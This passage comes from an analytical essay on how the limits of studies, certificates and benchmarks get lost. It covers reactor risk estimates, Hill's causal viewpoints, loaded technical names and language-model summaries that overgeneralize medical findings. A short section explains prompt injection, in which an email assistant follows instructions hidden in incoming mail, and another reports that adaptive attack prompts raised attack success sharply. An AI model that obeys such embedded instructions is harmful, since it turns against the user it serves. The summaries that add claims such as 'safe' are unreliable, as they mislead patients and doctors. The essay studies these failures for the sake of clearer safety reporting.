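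After complaints from Congressman Morris Udall, the regulator set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978. Hendrie (1979), the regulator's chairman, listed the group's findings in a statement to Congress the following January. The group called the executive summary a poor description of the study and found that people had misused it in debates about reactors. Lewis said it was a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, not a summary. The group couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but thought the study had greatly understated their margins of error. It blamed inadequate data, questionable statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures.

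In its graphs of deaths, the summary allowed for probabilities five times higher or lower than its estimates. If the same factor applies to core melts, 100 reactors would have a core melt every 40 to 1,000 years. If the correct factor were 50, the interval could be from 4 to 10,000 years.

On 18 January 1979, the regulator withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. The Lewis group had praised the study as a substantial advance, and the regulator still supported wider use of the study's method, probabilistic risk assessment. Staff could use the method to compare the importance of possible accidents or the merits of two designs, but not to estimate absolute probabilities of failure without adequate data. They also had to enclose the Lewis report and the new statement with every copy of the study they sent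 out, which in effect attached a scope statement to the study more than three years after publication.

People could also interpret the withdrawal too broadly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained, in reply to a letter written five days after the statement, that it had accepted the Lewis report, not withdrawn support for the study.

In March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Commercial reactors had operated for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. At the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2%, or about 10% if the true probability was five times higher. One accident therefore suggests that the estimate may have been too low, but it can't show by how much.

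### Windows 2000's security certificate

A certificate under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, often combines a protection profile with an assurance level. The profile describes what a type of product must do and which threats it must resist. The level, from 1 to 7, indicates how thoroughly evaluators checked that the product meets its requirements. A product can therefore have a high level even if its profile is undemanding, and a buyer of software may see only that it has a certificate.

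In October 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate under the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which the US National Security Agency had published in 1999. The agency wrote that the profile suited a well-managed organization whose users weren't hostile, and that it protected against accidental or casual breaches of security but was not intended to protect against "determined attempts by hostile and well-funded attackers". Such profiles have to state which threats they assume are absent, so this limit was in writing three years before the certificate.

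Microsoft promoted the certificate as evidence of its commitment to security. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2003), Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, explained that because of the exclusion, a company relying on the certificate shouldn't connect its computers to the internet, use email, or install software from anyone it didn't fully trust. He also pointed out that a level 4 evaluation consists largely of checking documents. He concluded that the certificate gave buyers good reason to believe that Windows 2000 met the requirements it was evaluated against, but that those requirements were inadequate.

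This is slightly unfair to Windows 2000, because excluding an attack from an evaluation doesn't show that the attack would succeed. Microsoft had also asked the evaluators to check some functions that the profile didn't require, such as file encryption. But Shapiro was right about what a buyer could infer. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The worm didn't prove the certificate false, because the evaluation applied only to a far less hostile setting than the internet. Anyone who had relied on the certificate when buying Windows 2000 for an office with an internet connection had misapplied it.

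### Shannon's warning about information theory

Some authors have tried to stop misapplications of their own work. Claude Shannon, an engineer and mathematician at Bell Laboratories, founded information theory with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He wanted to know how much a message can be compressed and how reliably a noisy line can carry it. If a source chooses among messages with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information per message, in bits, is

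H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A message that is equally likely to be "yes" or "no" carries one bit. If "yes" is 99% likely, the average drops to 0.08 bits, because the receiver can usually guess the answer. These figures are the same whether the question is about coffee or a patient's survival. Shannon stated on the first page of "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" that the meaning of messages was irrelevant to the engineering problem.

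"Information" is an everyday word, and researchers were applying Shannon's information theory to psychology, biology, economics and the study of organizations within a few years of its publication. In a one-page editorial, *The Bandwagon* (1956), Shannon warned that the theory's popularity had outgrown its accomplishments. He wrote that its basic results were aimed in a very specific direction that was not necessarily relevant to the social sciences. He expected some of its concepts to prove useful there, but only after slow work with hypotheses and experiments. For example, experiments, not mathematics, would have to show whether people sometimes behave like an ideal decoder.

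In the same year, the psychologist George Miller considered in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) whether short-term memory holds a fixed number of bits. People could repeat about nine binary digits, which carry nine bits. They could also repeat about five words drawn from a list of 1,000, which carry about 50 bits at ten bits per word. Short-term memory therefore seems to be limited by the number of items rather than the amount of information. However, Miller found that a limit measured in bits worked well for judging the pitch or loudness of single tones. He had to learn by experiment which of the two tasks such a limit fit, because the answer could not be derived from a theorem.

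In *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), the historian Ronald Kline describes how engineers then argued about how far their field extended. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, replied to Shannon in the same journal and defended a broader view. Peter Elias, another information theorist, mocked the fashion in a 1958 editorial about an imaginary paper titled "Information Theory, Photosynthesis, and Religion". The engineers' own journal concentrated on communication and coding. Writers elsewhere kept borrowing the vocabulary, often as a metaphor, and "information" became a general term for what computers and the media handle.

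Shannon's warning seems to have had the most influence among engineers, who already understood the mathematics and could reject each other's papers. Other fields had already adopted the theory's terms by the time the warning came, eight years after the theory. Even among engineers, the editorial's effect is hard to judge, since they had their own reasons for wanting a journal about engineering.

### Hill's nine viewpoints

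The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill wrote his warning into the same paper as the idea. He had worked with Richard Doll on the link between smoking and lung cancer, which nobody could test by assigning people to smoke. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), a lecture to specialists in occupational medicine, he asked when an association between an exposure and a disease justifies the conclusion that one causes the other. He suggested nine things to consider:

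| Viewpoint | Question |
|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the disease among exposed people? |
| Consistency | Have different researchers found the association in different places? |
| Specificity | Is it limited to particular groups and particular diseases? |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? |
| Biological gradient | Does the risk rise with the dose? |
| Plausibility | Does a causal link make biological sense? |
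| Coherence | Does it fit what is known about the disease? |
| Experiment | Does removing the exposure reduce the disease? |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures have similar effects? |

Hill gave exceptions to his nine viewpoints as he listed them. Lung cancer killed smokers at nine or ten times the rate of non-smokers, which is a strong association, but a weak association can also be causal. For instance, few people who carry the bacterium that causes meningococcal meningitis fall ill. Plausibility depends on the biological knowledge of the day. After the list, he denied that anyone could usefully lay down "hard-and-fast rules of evidence" for cause and effect. He wrote that none of the viewpoints could settle whether an association was causal, and that none was indispensable. They were meant to help people decide whether any other explanation was at least as likely as cause and effect.

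Textbooks nevertheless turned Hill's viewpoints into the "Bradford Hill criteria", which expert witnesses in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals go through one by one. Using them as a checklist can mislead in both directions. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give the example of Down syndrome, which is strongly associated with birth order. Later-born children are more likely to have it because their mothers are older on average, not because of birth order. The association is strong, consistent and rises with each birth, so it would meet three of the criteria. A researcher who asked Hill's own question about other explanations would have been led to the mother's age.

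Hill's disclaimer also went slightly too far. As Rothman and Greenland point out, temporality is indispensable because a cause has to come before its effect. An exposure that began after the disease couldn't have caused it, even if it met the other eight conditions.

The checklist also leaves out Hill's final point, about how much evidence is needed before acting. He thought that slight evidence was enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, because little would be lost if the suspicion proved wrong. Fair evidence would justify replacing a suspected carcinogen at work. Only very strong evidence would justify making people give up something they enjoyed, such as smoking. In *The Missed Lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* (2004), Phillips and Goodman complain that people cite the list and overlook what he said about uncertainty and the possible losses from a decision. Counting the criteria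 an association meets does not account for those losses.

### Unstated, ignored or too late

The cases differ in whether anyone had written down the limit, and when.

| Case | Limit | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger's O-rings | A safety factor assumes that the structure behaves as designed | Unstated in the officials' argument |
| Crater | Debris of up to 3 cubic inches | Stated and overridden |
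| *Reactor Safety Study* | Two plants, early deaths only in the main comparisons | Stated, but easy to miss |
| *Reactor Safety Study* | Much wider margins of error | Stated too late |
| Windows 2000 | No determined, hostile attackers | Stated and ignored |
| Information theory | The meaning of messages is irrelevant | Stated and ignored |
| Information theory | Each use in a new field needs its own experiments | Stated too late |
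| Hill's viewpoints | They are not rules | Stated and ignored |

Challenger is the only case in which nobody had clearly stated the limit, though any engineer could have found it in the definition of a safety factor. In most of the other cases, the limit was in writing before the misuse. This doesn't show that written limits usually fail, because engineers who respect a model's range don't cause accidents that a board has to investigate.

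People ignore stated limits for different reasons. The engineers who used Crater knew its range and argued that the result was reassuring anyway. Many buyers of Windows 2000 had probably never opened the protection profile. Writers who turned Hill's viewpoints into criteria could have found the limit in the paragraph after his list. Stating the limit more prominently might have helped the buyers, but the engineers already knew Crater's range and needed pictures of the wing.

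Limits had more effect where someone could enforce them. The nuclear regulator could order its staff not to rely on the study's absolute probabilities, and information theorists could reject papers for their own journal, but Hill had no control over textbook writers.

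## How limits get lost on the way to readers

Textbook writers turned Hill's viewpoints into a checklist, but probably few of them meant to misrepresent him. People often drop limits out of habit when they name, remember, summarize or cite research. Some people also benefit when limits are dropped, though this is harder to prove than it seems.

### Names that claim too much

A researcher can overstate a result before running any tests by giving part of a program a flattering name. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned his colleagues about labels such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". Programmers normally name a part after its purpose, and McDermott accepted this for well-understood tasks. If a part called SORT fails to put a list in order, the failure is obvious. But nobody knew how to write a program that understands, so a researcher who called a program's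 main loop UNDERSTAND was assuming what he had to prove. McDermott advised him to call it "G0034" and see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 did some part of understanding. He could also name it after what it did, for example NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER.

Suppose a hospital's software has a part called ASSESS_DANGER, which adds a patient's age to their number of past admissions. A doctor who sees the name may assume that the calculation includes symptoms. She wouldn't make that mistake if it were called ADD_AGE_AND_ADMISSIONS.

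In *wishful mnemonics*, levon003 (2023) recounts that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later listed "the lure of wishful mnemonics" among the fallacies in how people think about AI. Turner, who had come to doubt the relevance of his own theorems about power-seeking, applied McDermott's warning to AI safety in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024). His list of suspect terms includes "reward", "optimal", "agent" and "power-seeking". "Reward", for example, makes it easy to assume wrongly that a trained agent aims at it. Turner estimates that he spent about 3,000 hours on misdirected work because of such words. He also believes that much of the case for expecting AI accidents consists of "subtle word games".

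Several readers agreed that the terms are suggestive but rejected that conclusion. One replied that a well-known argument about AI takeover would still stand if a reader replaced "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". The same substitution exposes equivocation, and it is a better test than disliking a word. Another reader said that by "expectation" he meant a weighted average, not a conscious anticipation, and asked people to criticize faulty reasoning instead of vocabulary. Turner answered that he had called people confused only after talking to them and finding mistakes that matched their words. His testimony is good evidence that these names have misled some specialists, including himself, but it can't show how many.

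A third reader said that to resist a loaded term, he has to keep in mind both what the speaker probably means and what he himself would mean by it, and that he can't do this when he is tired. Loaded terms may therefore be most misleading to people who read quickly.

### Guessing what a term means

People outside a field often have only the name to go on. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), he says that people who hear a new term guess its meaning instead of looking up the original definition, and that if one meaning seems obvious, they assume it is right.

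Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. If a website pastes a visitor's words into a database command, the visitor can type in a command and the database may carry it out. Similarly, if a developer builds an email assistant by joining her instructions to the text of each incoming email, the model may follow instructions contained in an email. Many people who had never heard of SQL injection took "prompt injection" to mean typing a bad prompt into a chatbot to make it break its rules, which is called jailbreaking. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but is often the victim of a prompt injection.

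Specialists made the same guess. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, an article for a site that teaches people to use language models, Schulhoff (2024) admits that he thought jailbreaking was a kind of prompt injection until an online conversation changed his mind.

Suppose an email assistant refuses all 500 harmful requests in a test, and its seller advertises "protection against prompt injection". The test provides almost no evidence about how the assistant would handle an email asking it to forward an invoice, because nothing in that email looks harmful. Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks* complains that vendors promise such protection on their product pages without specifying which attacks they mean. Pillar Security is also a vendor and has an interest in criticizing rivals, but buyers can check the complaint by reading the product pages.

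Pillar Security also reports that OWASP and MITRE, whose threat lists security teams rely on, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Anyone who uses "prompt injection" in this broad sense can therefore cite a published classification. The broad definition began as a wrong guess, but it is now one of two in use, so a careful writer has to specify which one she means.

Martin Fowler, a writer on software development, named this process "semantic diffusion" in 2006. According to the definition quoted in Willison's *Semantic Diffusion*, someone coins a word, often with a good definition, and the definition weakens as the word spreads among people who don't take care to follow it. Fowler's example in *SemanticDiffusion* is "agile" software development. Although it has a written manifesto and many books, he had met people who thought it meant doing no planning. He thought diffusion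 tends to happen while an idea is fashionable, and more often to broad concepts than to specific technologies. If he is right, "alignment" is at much greater risk than "checksum". But this is one practitioner's impression, and he didn't count cases.

A term's meaning can broaden quickly. In February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, coined "vibe coding" for letting a model write code and not reviewing it. By 23 March, Willison was complaining that people used the term for any programming with AI. Karpathy replied that it would take some time to settle on definitions, and that he usually still looked at the code.

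For his next term, Willison chose a name whose meaning nobody could guess. A system has the "lethal trifecta" if it has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. He hoped that people would wonder what the three things were and look them up. McDermott's "G0034" works similarly, because a name without an obvious meaning can't suggest a wrong one. But people who don't look up the name learn nothing from it, and safety warnings often have to reach those people.

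### Generalizing by default

Readers can understand every word of a paper and still forget the limits on its findings. Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022), in *Generalization Bias in Science*, argue that scientists often generalize from a sample automatically, although researchers usually assume that they first consider how far the evidence allows them to go. They define "generalization bias" as a tendency to extend results from a sample to a broader population without intending to, even when the evidence doesn't justify it.

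Part of their argument is mathematical. To work out exactly whom a finding applies to, a researcher would have to decide whether it covers each person. For 100 people, there are 2^100 possible combinations of decisions, more than 10^30. She can simplify the task by grouping people by a few yes-or-no traits, such as whether someone is over 60. With k traits, there are 2^k groups and 2^(2^k) ways to choose which groups the finding covers. Three traits give 8 groups and 256 ways, but five give 32 groups and more than 4 billion. So she has to ignore most of the traits that might matter.

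This shows that nobody can work out the exact scope of a general claim, but not that researchers have to make one. They can write "The 40 students we tested slept better" without working out how far the result applies, so the case for an automatic bias depends on experiments.

The experiments are mostly about generics, which are sentences about a whole category with no word such as "some" or "most", like "Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks". In a 2015 study by Sutherland and colleagues, people tried to memorize statements about invented animals. On average, they misremembered 63.5% of the statements about "many" animals as generics, and they made this mistake more often than the reverse. Giving them a second task at the same time made no significant difference, which suggests that the change needs little thought.

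Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) told people that, for instance, 30% of "lorches" have some feature. People tended to accept the sentence "Lorches have this feature" as true. Others, who were told only that the sentence was true, expected more than 90% of lorches to have the feature. A writer can therefore sincerely make a general statement based on 30% of cases, and a reader can sincerely take it to mean nearly all of them, so the limit gets lost without either making an obvious mistake.

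Peters and colleagues acknowledge that these studies used Western participants and imaginary animals. They also note that people who hold a stereotype don't readily generalize from counterexamples, so the bias must depend partly on what someone already believes.

DeJesus and colleagues (2019) examined the titles, highlights and abstracts of 1,149 psychology articles and found at least one generic about the results in 89% of them. The use of generics was not associated with sample size. Many generics are well supported, however, so the 89% figure is not an error rate. Authors could also drop "in our sample" to meet a strict word limit, without any bias in their thinking.

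Scientists may also expect readers to supply the missing limits. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested whether readers do. They asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate how broadly conclusions from psychology and medicine applied and how credible they were. Each conclusion was written as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". Laypeople rated generics as broader and more credible than most scientists did. A scientist who writes "screening reduces deaths from lung cancer" for colleagues will therefore probably give the public a stronger message than she intended.

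Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues also put the questions to two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each. They had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings, but the chatbots' ratings were higher. However, a chatbot that rates a generic as broad might still summarize a cautious sentence faithfully.

### Summaries by language models

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries written by language models with the original texts. Four older models summarized 200 abstracts from leading journals, half of them medical, and six newer models summarized only the medical ones. Some of the models also summarized 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee called a conclusion "generalized" if it was a generic claim, was in the present tense, or recommended an action.

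In one study, young people with type 2 diabetes took 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide once a week for 26 weeks, and it controlled their blood sugar better than a placebo. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B model called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients in its summary of the study. The summary omits the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and it adds the word "safe".

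Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalized conclusion. Four newer models each summarized the abstracts, first after a simple request and then after a request that included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies". The table shows how many more summaries than abstracts had a generalized conclusion for each model and request.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
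|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these models produce broader summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one. They didn't test this explanation, and they tried only one wording. A more specific request, such as asking a model to keep the dose, the sample and the past tense, might work better. Lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is, reduced overgeneralization.

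The study also compared the models' summaries with those in NEJM Journal Watch, in which medical experts summarize new research for other doctors. The experts' summaries contained generalized conclusions about as often as the articles did. The paper describes the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain them, but this figure is a ratio of odds, and the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If 40% of the experts' summaries had a generalized conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would correspond to 76% of the models' summaries, which is less than twice as many. The paper likewise describes LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain generalized conclusions. With the simple request, 89 of the model's summaries and 20 of the abstracts contained them, or about four and a half times as many.

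The counts also give equal weight to small and large changes. In one of the paper's examples, a DeepSeek summary of a study of weight-loss surgery kept the patients and the comparison, and changed little except "was associated" to "is associated". Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that whether something counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. A parent who asks about dulaglutide wants to know whether it works now rather than whether it worked in a trial. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that a present-tense conclusion can be justified, and they measured only whether summaries were broader than their sources. The dulaglutide summary is still a serious failure, because a parent would also want to know that the trial lasted only half a year.

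A summary can also leave out a paper's limits because the model never received them. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model judged a paper's main result stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. Chatbots often can't get past a journal's paywall, so they may have only the abstract. The study used one model and one publisher. It doesn't repeat Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison, whose newest models date from early 2025, so it is unclear how often current models broaden the claims they summarize.

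Peters and Chin-Yee's own findings became broader as they reached the public. Peters's university, Utrecht, opens its announcement, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, with the claim that language models produce inaccurate conclusions "in up to 73 per cent of the cases". The 73% figure comes from one model and one type of request, and the study measured how broad conclusions were, not whether they were inaccurate. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than experts to oversimplify, "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". The comparison with experts used only 600 of those summaries, none of them written by Llama.

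The correct figures were in the paper, and people wrote both of these texts about a study of this same mistake. The announcement's "up to" is literally true, but a reader who doesn't know the range will probably remember 73%.

### Citation

When researchers cite a paper, they usually reduce it to one sentence, and later authors may copy that sentence without opening the paper. In 2009, the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced how this practice had given authority to the belief that beta amyloid, a protein found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, also damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. He mapped 242 papers and the 675 citations between them that concerned this belief.

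He found that authors tended to cite the studies that supported the belief and neglect those that weakened or refuted it. Papers with no data of their own, such as reviews, then added many more citations to the supportive studies. Some authors also cited hypotheses as established fact.

The 675 citations formed 220,553 separate chains supporting the belief. To see how, suppose ten reviews each cite the same ten papers, and those papers all cite the same experiment. That makes 110 citations and 100 chains from a review to the experiment. If ten newer reviews cite all of the first ten, there are 210 citations and 1,000 chains from the newest reviews. Someone who counts the supporting papers will be impressed unless they follow a few chains to the end and find the same study each time.

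Greenberg examined a single belief in a small field, so his study shows how citations can create unfounded authority but not how often they do. A finding's limits can also get lost in a single citation, as when Baes and colleagues overstated what the 2019 corpus study had found about "trauma". An author who relies on their sentence will repeat the overstatement.

### When bad cases become rare

A category can also widen while someone is using it, even without a new definition or an intervening summary. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, one at a time and asked whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots were blue throughout. For the other, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, and these participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

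Warning people that blue dots would become rare didn't stop them from counting more shades as blue, and neither did instructing and paying them to stay consistent. When blue dots became more common, the category narrowed. Categories widened in other judgments too. People judged more neutral faces threatening when threatening faces became rare, and they rejected more harmless proposals for scientific studies when unethical ones became rare.

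AI developers employ people to label a model's outputs as safe or unsafe, and unsafe outputs should become rarer as the model improves. Suppose that in January a labeller sees 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are clearly harmful and 100 are borderline. She marks all the harmful ones and 20 of the borderline ones as unsafe, a rate of 12%. In June she sees another 1,000, of which only 10 are clearly harmful and 100 are borderline. She again marks all the harmful ones, but now also marks 80 of the borderline ones. The reported rate is 9%, only a quarter lower than in January, even though the number of clearly harmful outputs has fallen by 90%.

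This application to labelling is partly conjecture. The closest study is the one of research proposals, which also involved moral judgements made one after another. But its participants relied on their own idea of what was unethical, while labellers often have written rules and worked examples and can discuss hard cases. Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images for a target miss it more often when it rarely appears, so a tired labeller might overlook the ten harmful outputs.

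A developer can test whether the labellers' standard has changed by mixing some of January's outputs into June's batch without telling them. If they mark more of those outputs as unsafe than they did in January, their standard has changed. The comparison of successive editions of the DSM worked in a similar way.

### Who gains from the broad reading

All of these mechanisms can operate without anyone wanting to mislead. In the study of summaries, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 100 medical abstracts and narrowed only 3 when given the simple request. Critics might suspect a person who made such one-sided errors of trying to attract funding or readers, but a chatbot has no career incentive to do so, which shows that one-sided errors are not enough to establish a motive.

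It is easier to document that someone benefited than that they meant to mislead. Greenberg obtained the text of grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found the same distorted citations there, sometimes used to justify the funding. Other examples are Microsoft's promotion of its Windows 2000 certificate, the nuclear regulator's press release on the reactor study, and OpenAI's choice of the higher of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores for its headline. In each case the broader or more flattering version and the party it helped are on record, but these records don't show whether anyone chose that version in order to mislead.

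Other explanations are still suspicions. Peters and Chin-Yee think that university press offices and marketing departments may exaggerate more than the experts at NEJM Journal Watch, because they need attention and funding, but they didn't study either group. They also suggest that companies unintentionally train models to overgeneralize, because the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones to careful ones. This is plausible, but the Claude models probably went through similar training and their summaries stayed close to the originals. Khlaaf and Myers West's claim that AI companies changed safety terms to speed up military sales is also a suspicion, as are accusations of safetywashing that rest only on a correlation between two benchmarks.

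Regulation can reward narrow readings as well as broad ones. A company gains if "safe" covers more of its products, but also if "incident" and "dangerous capability" are read narrowly, because those words can trigger reports and extra duties. NASA officials benefited from a narrow reading when they counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure only if it broke completely. Someone looking for the influence of incentives should therefore ask which reading favors the speaker.

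Overclaiming can also lead to lost funding. The US government sharply cut its support for machine translation in the 1960s after early systems disappointed it. McDermott joked that if researchers had called their work "word-by-word text manipulation", they might have kept their government money. But the cuts came years after the first promises and affected the whole field, so a researcher naming his own program had little reason to consider that risk.

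## What an explicit scope statement contains

A limit on a claim is easily lost when it is in a footnote or is never written down. Several fields have rules or proposals for stating limits where readers can find them. The rules and proposals differ because each field's are meant to prevent a different mistake.

### Which cases can test a theory

In 1985, the sociologists Henry Walker and Bernard Cohen argued that a theory needs scope statements, sentences that specify the conditions under which it applies. Few general statements about people are true everywhere. A critic can therefore refute almost any theory with an odd case, and its defenders can dismiss almost any refutation by calling the case odd. A scope statement settles beforehand which cases count. It gives a theory the form

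if S, then (if A, then B),

where S is the scope condition. Suppose a sociologist claims that people of higher status talk more, but only in groups that are working on a shared task. S is the shared task, A is higher status and B is talking more. A jury in which the doctors and lawyers hardly speak counts against the theory. A birthday party at which they hardly speak doesn't, because the guests have no task. If they dominate the party, that doesn't support the theory either, although its author may be tempted to count it.

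Markovsky (1996), in *Theory, Science, and "Micro-Macro" Bridges in Structural Social Psychology*, writes that theorists who leave out scope statements deceive either themselves or others about how general their theories are. That is too harsh, since a theorist may not know the theory's limits yet. Wikitheoria's definition, in which a scope condition establishes a "provisional" domain, allows for this.

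Markovsky also requires the parts of a theory to share at least one scope statement, because otherwise they may not apply under the same conditions. The same problem affects combined safety results. Suppose one team finds that a chatbot answers only 1% of harmful single questions, and another finds that a filter misses only 10% of harmful answers in long conversations. Multiplying these rates to conclude that one harmful request in 1,000 succeeds would be unjustified for either kind of conversation, because each team tested only one kind.

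### Whom a finding is about

Psychologists usually describe the people they tested but seldom say whom their conclusions are about. *Constraints on Generality (COG)* (Simons, Shoda and Lindsay, 2017) proposes that every paper reporting new data include a statement that identifies the target population and justifies the choice. If the participants were psychology students at the University of Illinois, for example, the researchers would state whether they expect the same result from students elsewhere, all adults or even all mammals, and why.

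The statement also covers the materials, the procedure and the historical setting. A 1990s study of attitudes to same-sex marriage, for example, might have come out differently in 2017. Authors must base any claim of generality on direct evidence or theory, and readers should treat a claim based only on theory as not yet supported.

Simons and his co-authors wrote sample statements for their own earlier studies. In one of those studies, researchers had led students to "remember" putting slime in a teacher's desk in first or second grade. The new statement discloses that a single researcher interviewed all the students and was good at making the suggestions, and that this may have increased the number of false memories. It also warns readers not to use the study's rate to estimate how often memories of childhood sexual abuse are false. The warning is well chosen because a lawyer might want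 to use the rate that way.

Authors can keep the statement short by leaving out obvious conditions, such as that people in a hearing experiment must be able to hear. They should include conditions that experts would suspect of making a difference, even if nobody has tested them. The statement ends with a standard sentence in which the authors state that they have no reason to think anything else matters. Elsherif's glossary entry, *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, explains that readers assume unlisted conditions don't affect whether the result will replicate.

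This default is less suitable for safety research. If an unlisted condition turns out to matter in a psychology study, a replication fails and psychologists learn something, but if it matters for a car's brakes, someone may be injured. People who rely on a safety result should therefore treat any unlisted condition as untested.

Parker (2017), in *Is overstatement of generality an Open Science issue?*, suggests that authors write two linked statements. One would describe what the sample alone supports, and the other would describe the wider range of cases in which the authors expect the result to hold, based on other studies or a known mechanism. Readers could then distinguish the evidence from the authors' expectations.

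### Attacks, settings and uses

Internet engineers publish their standards in documents called RFCs, each of which must have a section on security. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, observe that these sections had historically been weak. Their guidelines, also known as RFC 3552, require authors to sort attacks into three groups:

- attacks that are out of scope "(and why!)"
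- attacks that are in scope and that the protocol is vulnerable to
- attacks that are in scope and that the protocol protects against.

If a scope statement listed only the attacks a defense protects against, a reader couldn't tell whether the authors had failed to stop an unlisted attack or had never thought of it.

The guidelines also list attacks that every author has to consider, including eavesdropping, changing or deleting messages, and replay, in which an attacker records a message and sends it again. Authors must also discuss the use of their protocol across the global internet without firewalls, even if only to justify excluding it, because people often use protocols on the internet that were meant for closed networks. Under this rule, the National Security Agency would have had to explain why the security profile used for Windows 2000 excluded hostile attackers.

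Rescorla and Korver want authors to document their assumptions too. In their example, logging in with a Unix password is secure only to the extent that an attacker can't easily guess or obtain a password of at most eight characters. The example then describes how an attacker might do so, such as by intercepting an unencrypted login. An administrator can check whether her own network allows that.

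The main claim of a safety case states its limits by naming the use and the setting. If a hospital moves an infusion pump from a ward to an ambulance, the claim about the ward no longer covers it, and engineers have to consider vibration and battery life. When engineers draw a safety case as a diagram, they can attach the context and assumptions to the claims that depend on them, so readers can see the limits alongside each claim.

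Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for AI in 2019, the model card, which developers publish with a model. It lists the intended uses and users, and also out-of-scope uses, especially those people might mistakenly think the model is suitable for. Their sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs gives both a non-claim and the reason for it. It states that the program is unsuitable for detecting emotions because the people who labelled the training photographs judged how faces looked, not what anyone felt.

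More recent reports on AI models contain both tested conditions and non-claims. In 2025, Anthropic gave a tested condition when it said it had run a test of Claude Opus 4.1 only in English, but readers have to work out for themselves what doesn't follow from that. In 2026, METR gave a non-claim when it said it had not assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 had particular alignment properties, directly warning readers against a conclusion they might draw.

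### AILuminate's grades and disclaimers

The AILuminate benchmark, from the industry association MLCommons, shows how hard it is to keep a scope statement attached to a simple grade. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* describes an earlier version with 43,090 test items, but tells readers not to use it to assess the safety of AI systems.

Version 1.0 of the AILuminate benchmark is meant to inform real decisions. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines its scope by the kind of system (general-purpose chatbots), the hazards (12 categories, from violent crimes to unqualified legal advice), the interaction (one prompt and one reply) and the locale (initially US English). MLCommons also explains that it excludes bias because detecting it takes longer or repeated interactions.

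The results page, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, adds that the benchmark is about "a naive or moderately knowledgeable user" who intends to harm others or themselves. This excludes skilled attackers, who may be much more effective. Ghosh and colleagues report preliminary work in which a program that kept adapting its prompts increased their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

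The page states plainly, as its main non-claim, that performing well "does not mean that your model is safe", only that the testers have not identified critical weaknesses. Unfortunately, it introduces this by saying the tests have only "negative predictive power". Doctors use a similar term, negative predictive value, for how far they can trust a test that finds nothing wrong. A doctor might therefore take the phrase to mean that a clean result is reassuring, the opposite of what MLCommons intends.

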